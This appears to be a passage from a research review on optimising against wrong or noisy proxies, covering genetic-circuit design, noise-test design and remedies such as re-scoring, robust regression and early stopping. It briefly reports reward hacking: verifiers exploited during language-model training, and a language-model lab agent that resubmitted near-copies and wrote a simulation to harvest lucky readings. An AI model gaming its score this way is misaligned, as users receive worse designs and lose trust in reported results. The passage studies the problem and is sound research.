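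These figures are better evidence that regret exists than of how large it is, for two reasons. First, the enumeration tried each set of gates in only one order, although the order can matter. When Flynn checked eight combinations with all orders included, regret stayed above zero in every one, but the worst value dropped from 0.999 to 0.123. Second, the reference scores combine measurements of individual gates, and nobody tested the complete circuits in a laboratory.

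### The same search under two references

A large regret at the proxy's optimum matters only if a real search gets close to that optimum. Flynn ran an evolution strategy and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on the choice of gates, with 16 set-ups and 30 runs of each. On average, the designs they returned had 0.79 to 3.25 times the growth-burden regret of the proxy's optimum. Values above 1 are possible because a search can stop at a design with a slightly lower proxy score but a much worse reference score.

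He also had language models propose circuits, without changing the models. When each model refined its earlier proposals using their proxy scores, mean regret rose from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. With an evolutionary procedure, it rose from 0.605 to 0.711 over four generations. Under best-of-$n$ selection, which returns no scores to the model, regret fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and stayed at about 0.88 for the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest pressure, Opus found the exact proxy optimum in 86 per cent of runs and Haiku in 60 per cent, but Opus served the user slightly worse, with 0.053 more regret on average.

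A matched control shows that hard optimisation is not harmful in itself. For one yeast circuit, Flynn judged the same proposals, selected by the same proxy scores, against two references. The proxy optimum has a regret of 0.771 when the reference is growth burden and exactly zero when it is the separation between "on" and "off" cells.

| Selection pressure | Regret on growth burden | Regret on cell separation |
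|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.558 | 0.313 |
| Second | 0.575 | 0.291 |
| Third | 0.623 | 0.248 |
| Fourth | 0.628 | 0.233 |
| Highest | 0.674 | 0.199 |

This result is a serious problem for the argument from noise tolerance. The optimiser, designs and scores were identical for both references, so a test of how well the search recovers the proxy's optimum under noise would have given the same result for both. That test could not have shown that more search would make things worse for a user who cares about growth and better for one who cares about separation.

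### What helped with the wrong simulator

Some of the remedies Flynn tested in effect rely on premise 2, because they treat the simulator's error as random uncertainty. He created an ensemble by varying the simulator's parameters, then favoured designs that scored well even under unfavourable settings. Such risk-averse methods would make sense if scores varied most across the ensemble for the designs that the simulator overrates.

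The risk-averse selections performed poorly. Of 608, 61 had less regret than the ordinary choice, 137 had more and 410 had the same. Disagreement between ensemble members was almost unrelated to the loss on the reference, with a median rank correlation of 0.09 in absolute value. Flynn suggests that the ensemble covers uncertainty in the parameters but not errors in the simulator's structure. If every version leaves out the burden on growth, they can all give a good score to a design that grows badly.

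He also compared remedies in searches with a fixed budget equivalent to two seconds of computing. The table gives the share of the proxy optimum's regret that each search recovered. A value of 1 means the search found the reference optimum, 0 means it did no better than the proxy optimum, and a negative value means it did worse.

| Score used in the search | Yeast, growth | Yeast, signal quality | *E. coli*, growth | *E. coli*, signal quality |
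|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator | 0.01 | −0.72 | −0.72 | 0.16 |
| Risk-averse ensemble | 0.15 | −3.50 | −1.98 | 0.06 |
| Cheap score plus learned correction | 0.77 | too costly | −0.48 | too costly |
| Reference only | 0.94 | −2.17 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Using the reference throughout worked well for growth burden, where a reference evaluation uses only about twice as much of the budget as a proxy evaluation. For signal quality it uses 67 times as much, so the budget allowed only about 32 evaluations, and on the yeast library the search hardly got beyond its starting designs. Optimising the reference can therefore lead to a worse design than optimising the proxy if the budget allows too few evaluations.

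The learned correction is fitted to 64 designs that have both reference and proxy scores, and it predicts the difference between the two. It improved on the proxy score for growth in both libraries, though in *E. coli* the result was still worse than the proxy optimum. For signal quality, the 64 reference evaluations alone would have required twice the budget. In separate tests, corrections for signal quality often predicted poorly for the designs that the optimisers returned, because these differed from the designs used to fit the corrections.

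Another approach was to switch from the proxy score to the reference partway through the search. For growth in yeast, switching after a quarter of the budget recovered 0.89 of the regret, and switching halfway recovered 0.78. Starting with the reference and finishing with the proxy score recovered only 0.17, because the last part of the search followed the wrong objective.

A simple re-scoring rule gave the most consistent results. It finds the designs with the best proxy scores, uses 34 per cent of the budget to evaluate them with the reference, and picks the best of those. Across 360 combinations of library, circuit, reference and budget, its mean regret was 0.016 above that of the best available method, compared with 0.305 for the proxy score alone and 0.034 for the reference alone. Re-scoring beat the proxy score in 330 cases and at least matched the reference alone in 198. Flynn chose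 34 per cent using the same data, so it may work less well on other data. The rule also needs at least one good design among those with the best proxy scores, and a user who examines only those designs will underestimate the regret.

Re-scoring helps because it adds information about the true objective. Repeating the proxy simulation would return the same scores and leave the regret unchanged, although repetition would be a sensible response to random noise.

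### When does a wrong proxy act like noise?

Premise 2 would be true if the proxy's errors had the same distribution for all designs of equal true value and were independent between evaluations. A search could then find no feature that reliably raises the score without raising the true value. A frozen perturbation, fixed for each design but unrelated between designs, meets only the first condition, so it resembles noise only for a method that compares many different designs.

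In practice, it may be enough that the optimiser can't exploit the error, even if the error depends on the design. Egashira and colleagues found several examples. When their verifier accepted wrong answers only within a certain range of lengths, most runs learned more slowly but did not get stuck, because the models found it hard to hit that range. When the word "python" triggered a false acceptance only half the time, training was close to ideal. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw had no effect on it. A different model, or longer training, might still find the same flaw, so this kind of safety depends on the optimiser as well as the proxy.

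Systematic errors can be harmless even when the search triggers them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on new problems. Errors that preserve the ranking of designs are also harmless.

We can check premise 2 by seeing whether the error rate changes as the search proceeds. With random errors, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts stays the same during training. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept answers close to the right one, this share rose to nearly 100 per cent within about 50 steps. Gupta and Joshi report a similar shift for a natural verifier without reference answers, which rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent from strong ones.

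This check requires the true value of at least some designs. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record can replace it. Suppose every answer the verifier accepts is right in one world, and some are wrong in another. If the verifier gives the same scores in both, the model produces the same answers with the same probabilities, and the two records have the same distribution. Any test that uses only the record will therefore report wrong answers just as often in the first world as in the second. Checking whether some of the accepted answers are actually right helps in a way that collecting more data from the same verifier doesn't.

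For Ada's user, premise 2 fails if the optimiser can vary the lithium salt, because the error in the score then depends on a setting the optimiser controls. An optimiser that finds the peak pseudomobility despite 20 per cent noise in the readings will also find the salt setting that inflates the score.

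## How should a two-stage noise test be built and read?

To find out whether an optimiser's tolerance to noise carries over to a wrong proxy, an experimenter needs a test with both noise and a wrong proxy. Ideally, the experimenter would multiply the raw measurements by random factors in some runs and the intermediate values in others, compare several black-box optimisers, and judge their designs by a separate true objective. No published experiment seems to do all of this, but several do part of it.

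Thomas and colleagues added noise of two sizes to the final score and judged recipes by their true loss, but their score had no systematic error. Khanna-Reiter and Grimm corrupted only the score that ranks candidates for testing. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues moved noise from a robot's sensors to its actions, but their sensor errors were additive. Arunkumar and colleagues came closest to a two-stage test because they compared noise on an extracted measurement with wrong formulas on the same task, but they trained language models with a single method and applied no random factors to precision or recall.

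### A generator with separate controls

PyEPO, a software library, offers a useful model. It generates data for "predict-then-optimise" problems, in which a model predicts costs and a solver then finds the cheapest decision. In one of them, the decision is a route across a grid, and the model predicts the cost of each edge from a set of features, such as the weather or the time of day. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, give the formula for the cost of edge $j$ in case $i$, which we can write as

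$$y_{ij}=\left[\left(\frac{u_{ij}}{3.5}\right)^{d}+1\right]\xi_{ij},\qquad u_{ij}=3+\frac{(B\psi_i)_j}{\sqrt p}.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is a list of $p$ normally distributed features, and the matrix $B$ links them to the edges. The factor $\xi_{ij}$ is uniform between $1-w$ and $1+w$, so it has mean one and a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt3$. The predictor is linear, so it has the right form when the degree $d$ is 1, and the true relation moves further from linear as $d$ increases. The experimenter can therefore set the noise with $w$ and the misspecification with $d$.

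Mandi and colleagues used $d=6$ and $w=0.5$ throughout. On a 5-by-5 grid, a model trained to predict costs accurately chose routes that cost 45 per cent more than the best ones on average, compared with 31 to 36 per cent for models trained on the quality of the decision. Because both controls were fixed, we can't use these figures to separate the loss caused by noise from the loss caused by misspecification. The study also measured regret with the noisy costs, so even a model that predicted every noise-free cost exactly would have some regret. A noise test should keep the noise-free costs and score against them.

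*Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) raised the degree from 1 to 2 and 4 on a 4-by-4 grid, with normal noise added to the costs in a fifth of the training cases. The paper's own method uses a small set of clean cases to find harmful training cases and give them less weight. The table shows mean regret on clean test cases.

| Training of the linear predictor | $d=1$ | $d=2$ | $d=4$ |
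|---|---|---|---|
| All costs clean | 0.851 | 0.397 | 0.234 |
| Some costs noisy, equal weights | 1.003 | 0.572 | 0.348 |
| Some costs noisy, harmful cases given less weight | 0.944 | 0.486 | 0.290 |

PyEPO rescales the costs with the degree, and Zhang and colleagues warn that regret isn't comparable between columns. The fall in regret as the degree rises therefore doesn't show that misspecification helps. Within the columns, their method removed 39, 49 and 51 per cent of the damage from noise, so it kept working when the predictor had the wrong form.

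The noise raised regret by 18 per cent at degree 1, 44 per cent at degree 2 and 49 per cent at degree 4. This doesn't prove that noise does more harm to a misspecified model, because rescaling the costs may also have changed the relative size of the added noise. To isolate the loss from misspecification, the experiment would also need a second predictor, of the correct degree, in each column.

### From the generator to a black-box test

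PyEPO's solver uses the cost formula, so the experimenter has to hide the formula from the optimiser being tested. Suppose the optimiser chooses a route between opposite corners of a 10-by-10 grid, tries to lower the total cost, and receives only that total. Every route has 18 edges. There are 48,620 routes, few enough for a computer to check them all and find the best.

The values $u$ of the edges on the route are the raw measurements, and the edge costs $z=(u/3.5)^6+1$ are the intermediate values. The score is the sum of the edge costs, which equals the true objective when there is no noise. To make the proxy deliberately wrong, the experimenter changes the exponent to 1 in the score but leaves it at 6 in the true objective.

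The wrong proxy is usually a fair guide because edges with a high $u$ have a high cost under both formulas, but it gives too little weight to a single very bad edge. Suppose route A has 18 edges with $u=3$, and route B has 17 edges with $u=2.8$ and one with $u=4.9$. The proxy cost is 33.4 for A and 33.0 for B, so B ranks better. The true costs are 25.1 for A and 30.0 for B.

Fitting the true objective to real data could make it more realistic. *BoLT* (Chew, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tuning tasks for language models, provides neural networks, called emulators, fitted to more than 22,000 real evaluations. Optimisers can query these emulators with very little compute, and the noise-free value is always available. For one task, the emulator's ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ranking when the settings were randomly spread, but only 0.66 for the settings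 that optimisers visited in real runs. This inaccuracy does not affect the regret in a noise test, because the emulator is the true objective there, but it limits how far the results apply to real training.

### Placing the noise

In the measurement-level condition, a random factor multiplies each $u$ before the program computes the costs. In the intermediate-stage condition, it multiplies each $z$. A convenient factor is

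$$\varepsilon=\exp\!\left(\sigma g-\tfrac12\sigma^2\right),$$

where $g$ is standard normal. It has mean one and is always positive. PyEPO's uniform factor never goes above $1+w$, so it can't produce the extreme readings that matter most under strong selection. Tail shape therefore deserves its own condition.

In the frozen condition, each edge keeps its factor for the whole run, so the same error affects every route that uses the edge. Frozen noise is harder to set up when the settings are continuous. If every design has its own independent factor, an optimiser can escape a bad draw by changing a setting very slightly, which in effect makes the noise fresh again. To prevent this, $g$ should be a smooth random function of the design, so that neighbouring designs have similar errors.

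The experimenter then varies one thing at a time. Two stages, three noise sizes, fresh and frozen factors, and four optimisers make 48 noisy conditions. Testing each with both the right and the wrong proxy makes 96, and eight noise-free conditions bring the total to 104. With 30 seeds per condition, that is 3,120 runs, which is feasible in a simulation where an evaluation takes a fraction of a second.

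### Matching the noise

The same percentage of noise can have different effects at two stages, as in the example of sixteen averaged measurements. In the route test, the difference depends on the degree. An edge whose measurement is $u=3.5$ costs 2 at any degree. Noise of 10 per cent on $u$ changes that cost by about 5 per cent at degree 1 and 30 per cent at degree 6, while 10 per cent noise on the cost itself stays at 10 per cent. For a route of 18 such edges with independent errors, the total cost at degree 6 has an error of about 7 per cent when the noise is on the measurements and about 2.4 per cent when it is on the costs.

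To match the stages, the experimenter can pick a few hundred random routes, score each many times, and adjust the noise until the same share of route pairs is in the wrong order at both stages. The match is only approximate, because for an edge with $u=3$, noise of 10 per cent on $u$ becomes 17 per cent of the cost rather than 30. Matching also doesn't equalise the curvature effect, which shifts the mean score, so the experimenter should record that shift separately. The experimenter should report results for both equal nominal noise and matched noise, since a laboratory may know only how accurate its instruments are.

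Test problems also need to be matched in scale, since their scales can differ by many orders of magnitude. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* brings its ten functions to a common scale, dividing one by 93,767 and another by about $3.3\times10^{14}$.

Chew and colleagues offer a guide to realistic noise levels. They repeated real training runs five times with the same settings. In the task of choosing fine-tuning settings such as the learning rate, accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. In the task of choosing a mixture of training data, the score was the mean of three tests.

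| Score | Standard deviation, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 1.31 |
| Mathematics | 2.74 |
| Programming | 1.01 |
| Mean of the three | 1.14 |

Independent errors would give the mean a standard deviation of 1.07 points, close to the measured value. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.14 points to each of the three tests would give their mean a standard deviation of only 0.66. The noise also depends on the design, which a test with the same noise for every design would miss. The mathematics score varied most for mixtures with a lot of mathematics and few instruction-following examples in the first stage of training.

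### Controls and pairing

The noise-free run with the right proxy shows how well an optimiser searches under ideal conditions. Its performance under noise can differ sharply, as Novák, Zelinka and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive Differential Evolution and Multistart Search for Noisy QAOA Optimization*. They compared ten optimisers on QAOA, a method in which a conventional optimiser tunes the angles of a quantum circuit so that the circuit finds good solutions to a combinatorial problem. They simulated a circuit with six angles on four problems, with 25 runs per condition. Restarted BFGS, which estimates slopes from small differences between scores, had the best average rank without noise but fell to ninth at both levels of additive noise on the score.

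The noise-free run with the wrong proxy is a positive control because it contains a known fault that a good test should detect. If an experimenter finds no harm from either the noise or the wrong proxy, the budget may be too small for any fault to matter.

Several kinds of wrong proxy are useful. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses sign-flipped scores and shuffled scores, which keep their distribution but lose their connection to the items. Flipping the sign made the true gain negative, but one of the paper's forecasts, which depends on the scale and reliability of the scores, still predicted a large gain. Such a forecast would fail the positive control.

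A flipped sign does harm from the start, whereas many proxies fail only after the search moves far from the data they were trained on. In *Janus* (2026), a proxy for green fluorescent protein was trained on variants close to the natural protein and then guided a search over much more distant ones. The proxy score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. The route proxy above falls between these two cases, and the experimenter can adjust its exponent until it misorders as many random pairs as the noise does. Any remaining difference in the outcome then comes from the structure of the errors rather than their frequency.

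Within one seed, all conditions should use the same objective and starting designs. *STaSBO* (2026) does this for Bayesian optimisation. For each seed, it moves the optimum to a random place in the search space and gives every version of the optimiser the same five starting points. If regret has a standard deviation of 10 across seeds and the results of two conditions have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 6.3 with shared seeds and 14.1 without. Sharing seeds therefore cuts the number needed for the same precision by a factor of five.

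More seeds on the same objective can't show whether a result holds on other objectives. When Novák and colleagues added two new instances of each of their four problems, the broad advantage of population methods under noise remained, but the best individual method often changed. They point out that even if one method wins on all three instances, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.25. It takes six wins out of six to get below 0.05.

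### Visited and selected designs

An optimiser can evaluate an excellent design but select a worse one because noise gave the worse one a better score. Novák and colleagues therefore report two exact errors, one for the best design visited and one for the design with the best noisy score. The best design visited is identified by its exact value, which the optimiser never receives. The table shows some of the results at the higher noise level, a standard deviation of 0.044 on the study's normalised scale. The ranks are averages over four problems and two budgets, and the gap is the typical difference between the two errors after 30,000 evaluations.

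| Optimiser | Rank by best design visited | Rank by design selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| iL-SHADE | 2.0 | 3.1 | 0.026 |
| CMA-ES with restarts | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.015 |
| jSO-lite | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.028 |
| CMA-ES, single run | 6.4 | 4.5 | 0.011 |
| BFGS, single run | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.000 |

iL-SHADE and jSO-lite are forms of differential evolution, which builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. iL-SHADE was best at finding good designs, but CMA-ES with restarts was better at ending up with one. On one of the problems, the median error of jSO-lite was 0.022 for the best design visited and 0.054 for the one selected. A small gap isn't a merit in itself, since a single run of BFGS had no gap only because it hardly found anything good to lose. It also stopped early, typically after about 520 of the permitted 30,000 evaluations in the noise-free runs, so a test should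 record how many evaluations each method really uses.

Novák and colleagues applied the same selection rule to every optimiser. A fair test should also score each method's own recommendation, which for CMA-ES could be the centre of its search distribution.

With a wrong proxy, we can separate three losses. Let $a$ be the visited design with the best true value, $b$ the one with the best noise-free proxy score and $c$ the one the optimiser selects. If $V^*$ is the best true value available, then

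$$V^*-V(c)=\underbrace{V^*-V(a)}_{\text{search}}+\underbrace{V(a)-V(b)}_{\text{proxy}}+\underbrace{V(b)-V(c)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

In the earlier example of three films, the unlucky reading led the optimiser to the longest-lived film. The search loss is zero, the proxy loss is 500 hours and the noise loss is −500 hours. These sum to zero, so a test that reported only the total would show a perfect result. Noise can also steer the search towards worse designs, which counts as search loss here. The experimenter should therefore compare each noisy run with its noise-free partner.

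Scoring by true value also removes the reward for collecting lucky readings. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a language-model agent that mixed four inputs to match a target colour. In all three runs, it submitted near-copies of good mixtures to get a better score from favourable noise. In one run, it also wrote a simulation to work out how to optimise for lucky readings.

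### True value against budget

The experimenter should plot the true value of the selected design at many budgets. The true value of the best design visited never falls as the optimiser tries more designs, so plotting that instead would hide a Goodhart failure, where the optimiser ends up recommending something worse. Chew and colleagues' main regret curves use the best design visited, so they can't show such a decline.

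A single endpoint is not enough either, because one as poor as that in *Janus* could come from a search that improved and then declined, or from one that never improved. Progress can also stop early. Under the larger noise in Thomas and colleagues' study, the best true loss among all recipes that one language model tried was 0.644 after five evaluations and had fallen only to 0.637 after twenty.

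For most methods, one long run gives the whole curve. Some methods, such as iL-SHADE, shrink their population on a schedule set by the total budget, so their state after 10,000 of 30,000 evaluations differs from their state at the end of a 10,000-evaluation run. These methods need a separate run for each budget, as in Novák and colleagues' study.

### Reading the results

The patterns below refer to the true value of the selected design.

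| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Falls under fresh noise, recovers when the optimiser averages repeated scores | Random error | The noise loss shrinks with more repeats |
| Stays low with averaged scores, recovers when the program averages readings before applying the formula | Curvature | The loss disappears with a linear formula |
| Stays low despite repeats, only with frozen factors | A permanent random error | A new draw of the factors changes which designs win |
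| Rises and then falls with budget, even without noise | The search exploits the wrong proxy | The same search keeps improving with the right proxy |
| Falls with budget, only under fresh noise | Designs with the widest errors win | Repeats remove the decline |
| Differs between stages at equal nominal noise, but not at matched noise | One stage amplifies the noise | The formula predicts the amplification |
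| Shows no loss, even with the wrong proxy | The test is too weak, or the proxy's errors are harmless | A larger budget or a worse proxy |

Harm that grows with budget can also come from fresh noise with an unequal spread, so the experimenter has to look at repeats and budget together. Frozen noise is the hardest to tell apart from misspecification, since repeats help with neither. To separate them, the experimenter can redraw the factors. Under frozen noise, the search ends at different bad designs from one draw to the next, while a wrong proxy leads it to the same kind of bad design every time, such as a route with one very bad edge in the route example. Flynn's matched control, which judges the same search by two different true objectives, can also confirm that the harm comes from the proxy.

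The highest point of a measured curve is subject to the winner's curse, so an experimenter who uses the same seeds to find the peak and to measure the fall from it will exaggerate the decline. It is safer to find the peak with half of the seeds and measure the fall with the other half.

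## What limits the damage?

Averaging repeated measurements removes most of the noise that varies independently between them, and recommending the design with the best estimated value, rather than the best single reading, avoids the winner's curse. Averaging does not fix wildly wrong readings, a proxy that only correlates with the goal, a search that over-optimises the proxy, or intermediate scores that misdirect the search. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and each remedy depends on an assumption that can fail.

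### When some readings are wildly wrong

Averaging is a poor defence against a reading that is completely wrong, such as one from a probe that missed the film. Choromanski, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Blackbox Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem in black-box searches for robot controllers. Their method, RBO, makes small random changes $z_1,\dots,z_k$ to the current design $x$ and records how much each one changes the score:

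$$y_i=F(x+z_i)-F(x).$$

If $F$ is smooth, $y_i$ is roughly the slope of $F$ times the change. RBO estimates the slope as the vector $v$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|y_i-z_i\cdot v\right|$$

and moves the design in that direction. Ordinary regression squares the differences, so one huge error can dominate the estimate. With absolute values, the estimate behaves like a median. If five changes of equal size suggest slopes of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 102, ordinary regression gives 22 and RBO gives 2.

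Choromanski and colleagues prove that RBO still recovers the slope if an adversary replaces up to 23.9 per cent of the readings with any numbers, provided the number of readings is at least a fixed multiple of the number of settings $d$. If the readings the adversary leaves alone are off by at most $\epsilon$, the error in the slope is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon d\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ limits how quickly the slope changes. They also prove that the search approaches the maximum, but only if those readings are exact and the score is smooth with a single hill.

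The limit is 23.9 per cent rather than 50 because readings with larger changes get more weight. With a single setting, RBO's estimate is a median of the readings, each weighted by the size of its change. When the changes are normally distributed, the largest 23.9 per cent of them carry half the total weight, so an adversary who corrupts those readings can move the estimate to any value.

Choromanski and colleagues corrupted 20 per cent of the rewards for simulated robots. On a two-legged walker, RBO reached a median reward of 2,230 over five runs. ARS, a similar search method without RBO's protection against corrupted rewards, reached 172, and two policy-gradient methods reached 996 and 312. The protection made little difference for a running robot with a simple linear controller, where ARS reached 4,205 and RBO 4,220.

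None of this helps with a proxy that is wrong everywhere, because the regression relies on most readings being uncorrupted. If the pseudomobility score favours the lithium salt in every recipe, all the readings give a slope towards more salt, so none is an outlier and RBO accurately recovers the wrong slope. If the proxy is wrong in only one region and 10 per cent of the changes land there, RBO can ignore them. RBO cannot do this once the search has moved into that region, because every reading then comes from there.

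The guarantee is also weak for multiplicative noise on every reading, because there is then no accurate majority to rely on.

### When the proxy only correlates with the goal

Sometimes a user knows only that, among ordinary designs, those with higher scores tend to have higher true values. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the choice that does best in the worst case consistent with this knowledge. They work in reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses actions in a series of situations, but the idea is easier to explain with a list of designs. A policy $\pi$ then gives the probability of choosing each design, and the reference policy $\pi_0$ is the ordinary way of choosing.

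Suppose we rescale $P$ and $V$ so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. If their correlation is $r$, the true objective could be any function in the uncertainty set

$$\mathcal{V}_r=\{V:\ \mathbb{E}_{0}[V]=0,\ \mathbb{E}_{0}[V^2]=1,\ \mathbb{E}_{0}[PV]=r\},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average under $\pi_0$. Each of these functions has the form

$$V=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,U,$$

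where $U$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$. In the worst case, $U$ is lowest for the designs that $\pi$ chooses much more often than $\pi_0$ does. Substituting this worst $U$ gives the objective of Liu and colleagues:

$$\max_\pi\; r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}.$$

The divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $(\pi/\pi_0-1)^2$ under the reference policy $\pi_0$, so it measures how far $\pi$ departs from ordinary choices. The formula discounts the policy's proxy score by the correlation and subtracts a penalty for any departure that the gain in score doesn't account for.

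Suppose 100 films have normally distributed scores that correlate at 0.8 with their true value, and the reference policy picks a film at random. The highest-scoring film scores about 2.5. A policy that always picks it has $\chi^2=99$ and a guaranteed true value of $-3.8$, far below the average film. A policy that picks at random from the top 30 has a mean score of 1.16, $\chi^2=2.33$ and a guaranteed true value of $+0.33$. A correlation of 0.8 therefore guarantees a small gain for a broad selection, but it gives no useful guarantee for a single winner, which is what a black-box optimiser usually returns. If a policy picks designs that the reference policy never picks, the worst case is unbounded.

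Liu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. They compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy but optimises a single fixed proxy. In the table, 0 is the level of the reference policy.

| Task | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
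| Pandemic response | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language-model training | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min method had a better worst case than ORPO in all five tasks but a lower true reward in three. The comparison of true rewards favours ORPO, because it used the value of $r$ that gave the best true reward, and a real user couldn't know that value. In the pandemic task, ORPO ended below the reference policy and the max-min method ended above it. Most of that improvement seems to come from measuring the departure from the reference policy more accurately. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's estimator of this departure for longer, ORPO reached 1.18 in the pandemic task and had the best worst case of all in the tomato task (−1.09).

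Every worst case in the table is negative, so the guarantee still allows a policy to do worse than the reference policy. A second version of the method makes a stronger assumption, that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic task. Under this assumption, the worst case was positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But when Liu and colleagues recalculated it with the features of the actual true reward, one of which was missing from training, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the positive guarantee depended on knowing the right features.

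### When planning for the worst is too cautious

A policy that prepares for the worst value may give up improvements that are quite likely to be real. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this criticism of standard distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which maximises the worst value over a set of plausible reward functions. Their alternative, DRRO, minimises the worst *regret*:

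$$\min_\pi\;\max_{V\ \text{plausible}}\Big[\max_\beta\mathbb{E}_\beta[V]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]\Big].$$

$\beta$ is the policy the user would have chosen with full knowledge of $V$. A plausible $V$ that makes every option bad lowers the value of every policy but creates little regret, so it has little effect on which policy DRRO chooses.

Suppose a language model can give three answers, with proxy scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the absolute errors in these scores add up to at most 2. DRO ignores the scores and gives each answer a probability of one third, because its worst case is an error that lowers the score of the most likely answer. DRRO's worst case is an error that understates the value of a good answer it rarely gives, so it chooses probabilities of about 53, 43 and 3 per cent. The mean proxy score is 0.60 under DRO and 0.88 under DRRO.

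Wang and colleagues then trained language models against a learned reward and measured quality with a separate "gold" reward. The gold reward peaked at 1.43 with DRRO, 1.27 and 1.20 with the standard training methods GRPO and PPO, and 0.79 with DRO. DRO, the plain worst-case method, did worse than using no special protection. However, a user without the gold reward couldn't locate these peaks.

DRRO also works only if the real error lies within its plausible set. For example, it wouldn't have helped with Flynn's risk-averse choices of genetic circuits, because no version of his simulator included the burden on growth.

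### Stopping before the proxy misleads

Another approach keeps the proxy but limits how hard the search optimises it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why this can work. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it meets a face, then slides along that face. If the directions that raise the proxy and the true reward fastest are less than 90 degrees apart, moving through the interior always raises the true reward, but sliding along a face may lower it.

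A two-variable example shows this. Let $P=x$ and $V=x+y$, whose gradients are 45 degrees apart, with the limits $2x+y\le2$ and $y\ge-1$. Starting from $(0,0)$, the search moves right until it meets the boundary at $(1,0)$, where $V=1$. It can still raise $P$ by sliding along the boundary to $(1.5,-1)$, but $V$ then falls to 0.5.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a user who knows that the angle is at most $\theta$. The search should stop when

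$$\frac{\text{gain in }P}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin(\theta)\,\|P\|,$$

where $\|P\|$ is the steepest possible gain, which is 1 in the example. The first stretch gains 1 per unit of distance and the slide only 0.45. Since $\sin 45^\circ$ is 0.71, the search stops at $(1,0)$, just before the harm begins. But the rule must also hold for $V=x-y$, which is 45 degrees from $P$ too. In that case the slide would have raised $V$ from 1 to 2.5, and stopping gives up the gain.

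Karwowski and colleagues measure the harm by the *normalised drop height*, which is the difference between the highest true reward reached as optimisation pressure increases and the true reward at full pressure. Rewards are scaled so that the worst policy has 0 and the best has 1. They generated 30,400 cases in small artificial worlds such as grids and trees, with proxies that blended the true reward with a random one. The true reward dropped in 19.3 per cent of cases. The stopping rule removed every drop, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true objective. In the 80.7 per cent of cases without a drop, stopping early could only lose reward or leave it unchanged.

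The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than the user's bound. The rule also requires rewards to be linear in the frequencies. A film's score isn't linear in its dopant ratio and heating time, so Ada's user can't apply the rule directly to those settings.

### Why a little pressure can help

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that limited optimisation can make even a very uninformative proxy useful. They start from policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true objective. With $\pi_0$ spread evenly over the best of these, the agent solves

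$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

so a larger $\lambda$ means more optimisation pressure. "Goldilocks' Law", as they call the theorem, holds whenever some of these starting policies may turn out better than others. However few bits of information about $V$ the user can convey, there is then some proxy within that limit and some $\lambda>0$ for which the agent does better than the starting level.

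A short calculation shows why. For small $\lambda$, the solution multiplies the probability of each policy by roughly $1+\lambda(P-\mathbb{E}_0[P])$. The true value therefore changes by about

$$\lambda\,\operatorname{Cov}_0(P,V),$$

where the covariance is taken over the starting policies. If it is positive, a small enough amount of pressure must help. This agrees with the rise at the start of many measured curves, but neither the theorem nor the calculation gives the point where the curve turns.

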